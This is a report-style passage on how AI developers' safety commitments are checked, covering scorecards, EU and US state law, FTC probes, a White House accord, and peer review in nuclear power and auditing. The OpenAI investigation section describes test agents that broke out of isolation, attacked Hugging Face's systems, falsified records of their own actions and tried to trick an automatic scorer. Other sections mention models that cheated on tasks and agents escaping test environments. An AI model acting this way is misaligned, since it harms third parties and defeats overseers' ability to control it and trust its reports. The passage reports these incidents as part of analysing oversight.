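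Another approach is to test the models themselves. The start-up Gray Swan runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it processed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on its tasks in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the best model. A company cannot improve these results by writing a better policy. But most of the White House and Seoul promises concern what happens inside the company, often before a model's release, and testing a released model cannot show whether the company carried out a risk assessment when it said it would.

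### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

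The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the problem. OpenAI asked for the last question. METR had already published most of the others in a general plan for such investigations.

The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, which excluded earlier incidents during training and part of the later damage.

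OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they found limitations in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a larger set. It selected this set with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The researchers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

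To check whether their set was complete, they took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. None of the scorecards includes a comparable check, because their compilers do not know what the companies have left out.

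With this access, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had publicly given a different motive, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

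The access was still narrower than METR had asked for. The Decoder summarises METR's view of what a thorough investigation needs.

| What METR wanted | What the researchers got |
|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that made up the rest |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
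| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI also had some control over the report. The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI commented on the draft as well, and the researchers changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, so they could not comment on it.

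METR and Redwood took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They used it to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read in six days. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

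In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the paper criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, with a law to guarantee this if necessary.

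Both views have some merit. The researchers learned things they could not have learned from OpenAI's publications, and they were candid about the terms of their agreement. But OpenAI decided whether to admit them, and the researchers gave it no grade. They could not say whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments, because the agreement excluded the safeguards they would have needed to assess.

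Companies have also given access without a particular incident to explain. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information, according to The Decoder. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report was about risks from the models, so it did not establish whether the companies had kept their promises either.

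### Do the companies care about their marks?

Companies have mostly responded to questions about their commitments by describing what they do. In 2024, a journalist from MIT Technology Review asked the first seven White House signatories what they had done to meet their commitments, and all but Inflection replied. Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each on a web page, which Wang and colleagues recommend as a model for other companies.

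Wang and colleagues disputed some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave credit for this under public reporting, but for information sharing they wanted more than public material. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but it got no point because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

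The Future of Life Institute publishes companies' survey answers in full, but companies write them before the panel assigns grades, so they cannot use the answers to rebut their grades. A jurisdiction under Basel review can reply to its grades in the final report.

There is some evidence that the index has affected disclosure. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey "for the first time". Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering the survey earns credit in the index, so this is the easiest kind of improvement for a company to make, but a company also loses little by stopping.

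It is harder to show that a score has changed how a company manages risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks before the 2026 index, but the institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A law with penalties is a more obvious reason to publish than a grade of C. SaferAI rescored companies that updated their frameworks during its study, which resembles the Basel practice of giving credit for corrections. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that the study caused the updates.

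Research on an older index suggests that scores may affect companies indirectly, when others use them to put pressure on the company. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the 2018 index by Kogen, who read internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information to use in their campaigns.

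Companies have weakened some of the promises that the graders examine. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 did not, so anyone checking xAI against the final text would have had no threshold to apply. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, according to figures from AI Lab Watch that Stelling and colleagues cite.

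According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached limits the companies had set. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had established a lasting alternative. A developer can rewrite its own framework, and a review against the new version would find no breach, whereas a country cannot change the Basel text by itself to improve its grade. The institute's panel could consider these changes because it was not limited to the current text. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its pause commitment but still ranked it first, with the same C+ as in the previous edition.

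## What can public authorities check at an AI developer?

When companies signed the White House and Seoul commitments in 2023 and 2024, no public authority had the job of judging how a frontier developer manages severe risks. Since then the European Commission has gained powers over the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that their attorneys general can enforce. These authorities enforce legislation, which covers only part of what the companies promised, so the commitments themselves still have no official assessor.

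| Authority or scheme | Standard | Can it see inside the company? | Does it publish a judgement on a named company? | What can it impose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | Yes, it can demand documents and access to models | None so far | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| California | SB 53, including the company's own framework | Mainly through reports the company must send | Only if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
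| New York, from January 2027 | RAISE Act, including the company's own framework | Mainly through reports the company must send | Only if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | SB 315, including the company's own framework | Through an auditor the company hires | Audit results are subject to publication rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
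| US Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, by subpoena in an investigation | Only if it brings a case | Orders, and fines for breaking them |
| US federal review before release | A framework the government has not published | Early access to models, if the company agrees | No | Nothing |
| White House accord of 2026 | The company's own controls | Only the company's auditor can | No | Nothing |
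| British and American AI institutes | Their own tests | As far as the company agrees | Test results for some models | Nothing |
| OECD, for the G7 | An international code of conduct | No | Only the company's own answers | Nothing |

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Article 53 requires providers to document these models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires providers to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

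These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It now uses these powers through its AI Office. The office can start by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary and help from independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

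The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million.

The Commission's powers over AI developers are closer to a bank supervisor's than those of any other authority, but there are still large differences. A developer does not need a licence from the Commission to operate, and Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for routine examinations of every provider. The Commission also has no equivalent of the Basel Committee's four grades. It investigates a company when it has a reason to, so the absence of a case could mean that the company complies or that nobody has looked closely.

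A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how a company can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act allows companies to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 but remained subject to the Act.

The Code's chapter on safety and security resembles the Seoul commitments but is more detailed and adds reporting to a public authority, the AI Office. A signatory writes a framework, sends it to the Office, and reports on each model with systemic risk by the time it puts the model on the market. It has to consider four types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. With some exceptions, it also has to have independent external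 evaluators test its models. The company still chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments. But Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could find that a company that fully complied with a lenient framework had still broken the law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, dates them to 29 August and describes two groups of requests. The first group went to recipients the Commission did not name and concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training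 data nor joined informal talks with the office.

In October the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code, after they disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A panel of scientific experts that includes Yoshua Bengio is supporting the inquiry, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

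The inquiry may depend on whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the office would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the European market, as happened at Hugging Face. The answer matters because an unreleased internal model ran most of the agents in that attack. If the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, the Commission could not check much of what the Seoul signatories promised about assessing risks before deployment.

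The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer whose agents escaped without causing such harm might not have to tell the Commission, although the escape would reveal a lot about its controls.

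The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Enforcement also faces political pressure. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, while European civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

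### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that their models contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

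This last duty gives legal force to something the companies had only promised in Seoul. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore have let the companies weaken their pledges to pause, provided they disclosed and explained the change.

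Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the statute does not require regular inspections. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. From 2027 it is to publish an anonymized, aggregated annual report on incidents. State officials might therefore know which company had a serious problem when the public does not. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the attorney general another possible source of evidence.

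New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. The law creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining firms and closed Signature Bank in March 2023. However, New York does not require independent audits of AI developers.

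Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act every year and assess its internal controls. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

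The Act requires companies to implement their frameworks as well as publish them, so the audit should check compliance, for example whether the company ran the tests it described. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists provisions on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The Act also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

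The company chooses the auditor, so the auditor will not be an official assessor in the strict sense. The public authorities are the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, who divide oversight and enforcement between them. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of just over $500 million would risk about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. The fine would be trivial for the largest developers, and a published finding that they had ignored their own framework would probably do them more damage.

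Illinois also gives employees more ways to report problems than the other two states do. Large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the New York law has no whistleblower provisions.

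Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. However, a judgement against a company with no American office could be hard to enforce.

Two other California bills concern the people who would do the checking. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general could designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or damage caused by a certified model could use the certificate in its defence. AB 1405 proposed a state register where AI auditors would have to enrol and the public could report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit. In July 2026, Illinois was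 still the only one of the three states to require one, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

### When a broken promise is deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce some voluntary promises through consumer law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

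The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled by accepting an order that prohibited further misrepresentations and required independent assessments of its privacy programme every two years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the fine depended on the earlier order.

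The same reasoning could apply to a developer that tells customers it tests every model before release to see whether it can help someone make biological weapons, and then skips a test. The claim would be specific, public and false. It would be harder to show that the claim was material, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether it was tested for biological risks, though a business might well choose one for its security.

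The Seoul commitments are a weaker basis for a case. The companies made them to governments, many consumers have never heard of them, and qualifiers such as "if at all" and "as appropriate" make them hard to break. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it may not have deceived anyone.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating allegations of unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency then confirmed this to CBS News.

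Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. Investigators would need both the security documents and the consumer-facing materials to compare what a company did with what it told consumers. The source also said the FTC planned to question the companies' top executives.

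It is not publicly known whether the FTC's investigators are examining the Seoul or White House commitments. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that when the FTC confirmed the probe, it had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force on AI, which Engadget considers more interested in American leadership than in regulation. State attorneys general can also enforce consumer-protection law, and eight of them sued OpenAI under it the day before the subpoenas became public.

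### The White House accord

The Trump administration has mostly asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order under which companies can give the government access to powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft set a 90-day review period, but the final order reduced it to 30 days after the industry objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

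Outsiders cannot tell what standard the government applies in these reviews. In September a group of organisations asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should develop the framework in the open rather than confidentially. The arrangement is also voluntary, and if officials find a serious problem with a model, the public may never learn of it.

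On 29 September the US president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

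This is a clearer promise of outside review than anything in the Seoul text, under which companies need only disclose whether outsiders are involved. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certificate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies are to develop standards together.

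An auditor therefore has no agreed standard to apply yet. PwC could give an opinion on the FSB's accounts because accounting standards define what accounts should contain. One AI company might ask its auditor to test whether agents can escape from a test environment, while another might ask only for a check that the right policies exist. Both could then announce that they had passed an audit. Under the text, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish them.

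The administration has since added dates. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord. Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a company has named an auditor, but under these arrangements the company's own directors decide whether it has complied.

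The arrangements could become stricter. On 4 October the president created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He said the force was considering mandatory incident reports and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repetition. The government can evidently put pressure on a company without formal power to grade it, but the public cannot see how consistently it does so.

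The accord's signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### Model tests and questionnaires

The British and American governments each have an institute with the technical skill to test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Neither is a regulator. They depend on agreements with developers to test models before release, and they cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in testing.

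Public authorities sometimes publish test results for named models. In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and reported what the models could do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. The institutes did not assess whether the companies had kept their commitments, which test results alone cannot show.

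CAISI has also tested models without the developer's cooperation. In 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its model weights. One finding was that agents based on one of these models were much more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. So a public body can openly criticise a named developer. But CAISI was comparing a foreign company's products with those of American competitors, which is a different task from checking whether an American company keeps its promises.

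The G7, a group of large advanced economies, has no assessor either for its voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It agreed on the code in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The code lists 11 actions, such as managing risks, investing in security and reporting on models' capabilities and limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies describe what they do under the code. It published the first answers that April, from about 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

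The companies all answer the same questions, which makes them easier to compare than when each designs and publishes its own document. The OECD publishes the answers without grading them, whereas a Basel team would check a self-assessment and propose a grade.

### Which promises have an official checker?

Several of the companies' promises now overlap with legal duties. The overlap differs from promise to promise.

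| Promise | Who can officially check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | California now, and New York and Illinois as their duties begin. The European Commission receives the frameworks of companies that signed the Code. |
| Follow the framework (Seoul) | The same authorities. Only Illinois requires an annual audit, from 2028. |
| Set adequate risk thresholds (Seoul) | The European Commission, as part of a company's duty to reduce systemic risk |
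| Share information about risks with governments (White House 2023 and Seoul) | Only where a law requires a particular report |
| Research AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer (White House 2023) | Nobody |
| Hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee (White House 2026) | Nobody |
| Carry out the G7 code of conduct (Hiroshima) | Nobody, except where an action is also a legal duty |

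The only legal duties that public authorities oversee are those in the AI Act and the three state laws. The European Commission can investigate and judge a company's compliance with the Act. State attorneys general can sue over a breach of the state laws, but no state law requires them to examine every company regularly. The FTC can act on a deceptive claim about any of the promises, but it has no mandate to check whether a company has kept them all.

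No public body has a mandate to judge each signatory against the full text of the Seoul commitments, either set of White House promises or the G7 code. Some companies that made the same commitments in Seoul as Google and OpenAI may also fall outside the laws that cover part of those commitments. The main duties in California and Illinois do not apply to a company with revenue below $500 million, and the AI Act may not apply to it either if it does not offer its models in Europe.

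## How have other industries reviewed individual firms?

In several industries, companies have agreed on their own standards and had others check whether they meet them. Nuclear operators and American audit firms have reviewed one another, while airlines and technology companies have paid approved assessors to review them. Some of these schemes led companies to fix serious problems, but others passed companies that were in serious trouble.

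### Nuclear plants and their insurer

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for their plants and review them. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. The utilities' dues fund most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. INPO has about 305 permanent employees and borrows others from utilities for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

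INPO visits each plant roughly every two years. For a full peer review, a team of about 18 to 25 experts examines areas such as operations, maintenance, radiation protection and training. The experts watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observe the plant being refuelled or restarted. The next visit is smaller, and its size depends on how well the plant is doing. Between visits, INPO monitors data from every plant and sends the plant's managers a summary twice a quarter.

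INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5, and reports it to the utility's chief executive at a final meeting. The ratings are confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot find out how it did. Members must not pass INPO's reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

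The reports do reach an outside insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together. The NRC requires operators to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up their own sites after an accident, and many buy it from NEIL. INPO members that belong to NEIL have told INPO to send it their evaluation reports, which NEIL reads for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. Because the utilities share NEIL's losses, each also has a financial reason to want the others' plants to be safe.

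The NRC licenses the plants, inspects them and can shut them down. It checks whether they comply with federal rules, while INPO applies standards that often go further. If INPO learns of a breach that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. This arrangement has raised the worry that the NRC might leave too much to INPO. GAO (1991), a report by Congress's investigative office, examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight.

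The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how reviews by INPO and regulation by the NRC can reinforce each other. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not solved the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO told the owner that its management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president left within months. INPO had given the owner much the same message before, but the shutdown gave it more reason to act.

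There is good evidence that American plants have improved. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns are much less frequent, safety systems are more reliable and fewer plants have low ratings. The ratings are weaker evidence because INPO awards them. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to INPO, because every American plant was under both INPO and the NRC, which leaves no similar plants without peer review to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities and the NRC.

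Both organisations have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years. In 2003 INPO began special review visits in response to several such leaks.

Nuclear operators from around the world, including the United States, set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), after the Chernobyl disaster. According to WANO (2019), it was founded in 1989 and carried out its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. WANO gives each plant a confidential rating, which the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes as a measure of the plant's safety relative to the rest of the industry worldwide.

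WANO tightened its reviews after the 2011 Fukushima accident. WANO's *Peer Review* explains that it moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two. WANO says its post-Fukushima projects also covered severe accidents and the fundamentals of plant design, which suggests that it had given these subjects too little attention before. WANO has no single regulator behind it, because each plant answers to the authority in its own country. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator responsible for Fukushima had been too close to the industry.

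### Auditors who audited one another

American accountants chose peer review partly to avoid regulation. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered new laws for the firms that audit listed companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded in 1977 by setting up a system in which firms would review each other every three years. It also created a Public Oversight Board of people from outside the profession to monitor the system, and funded the board with the firms' dues. By 2001 about 1,200 firms belonged, and they audited some 17,000 companies, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

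A firm could ask the AICPA or an association of accountants to assemble a review team, but most preferred to choose and pay another firm. Two firms could not review each other. The reviewers assessed a firm's quality controls by interviewing staff and reading the files from a sample of audits. They did not repeat the audit work, so a firm with tidy files and well-prepared staff could hide a lot from them. They also could not test an audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although such audits were among the most likely to have gone wrong.

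Unlike INPO, the AICPA published the results. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, the reviewer was a single firm. An "unmodified" opinion meant the reviewers had found no serious weaknesses, though they might still mention less serious ones. A "modified" opinion meant they had found serious weaknesses, and an "adverse" opinion meant they had found very serious ones. Hilary and Lennox counted the publicly listed clients each reviewed firm gained or lost over the following year.

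| Opinion | Number of firms | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% |

Hilary and Lennox give two reasons to doubt that clients left the worst firms because they already knew the firms were bad. First, a firm's opinion had no significant link to the clients it gained or lost in the year before the opinion came out. Second, clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but not to those they could have noticed already. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have had clients that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had disciplined over misleading accounts.

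So clients did learn something from the reviews, at least about small firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client. Even for these firms, the study does not show that audits got better. Firms received worse opinions from nearby competitors than from reviewers they did not compete with. Competitors may have been more thorough, or may have had an interest in making a rival look bad.

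The reviews were much less informative for the largest firms. No major firm received an adverse or qualified report in 25 years, according to the PCAOB's *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech giving one official's personal views. Deloitte carried out the 1998 review of Arthur Andersen, like Deloitte one of the five biggest firms, and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte was reviewing Andersen again in November 2001 when Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, announced that it would correct several years of accounts. Deloitte then extended its review to the Houston office that had audited Enron.

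Andersen passed again with an unmodified opinion from Deloitte, which criticised how it had documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). Enron had already filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. SEC staff found that reviewers of the big firms often identified what the staff considered major mistakes and then ignored them in the final assessment, as CNN Money (2002) reported from a Wall Street Journal article.

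The Public Oversight Board could not do much about this because it depended on the profession for money and documents. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether audit firms were complying with independence rules, such as those restricting auditors from owning shares in their clients. Two weeks after the board agreed, the SEC revealed that an internal investigation at PwC had found more than 8,000 violations. In May 2000 the AICPA section that ran the reviews refused to pay for these checks. The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed on a more limited version, but when the board voted to disband in January 2002, it had still not received documents it had requested from the firms six months earlier.

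### A public inspector for audit firms

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced the reviews of listed companies' auditors with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which also sets auditing standards. Its own inspectors visit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. The PCAOB decides which audits to examine, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

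Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and securities brokers, so the audit firms cannot cut it off. The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for 2026, including $306 million from the fee. A government can still cut the budget, which was 9.4% lower in 2026 than the year before. The SEC's chairman stressed the need to avoid excessive burdens on businesses.

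The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but does not name the companies whose accounts were audited. It keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to act before the deadline, as the cut-off date does for countries under Basel review. Unlike the Basel cut-off, the PCAOB's deadline comes after the report, so a firm knows exactly what it has to correct.

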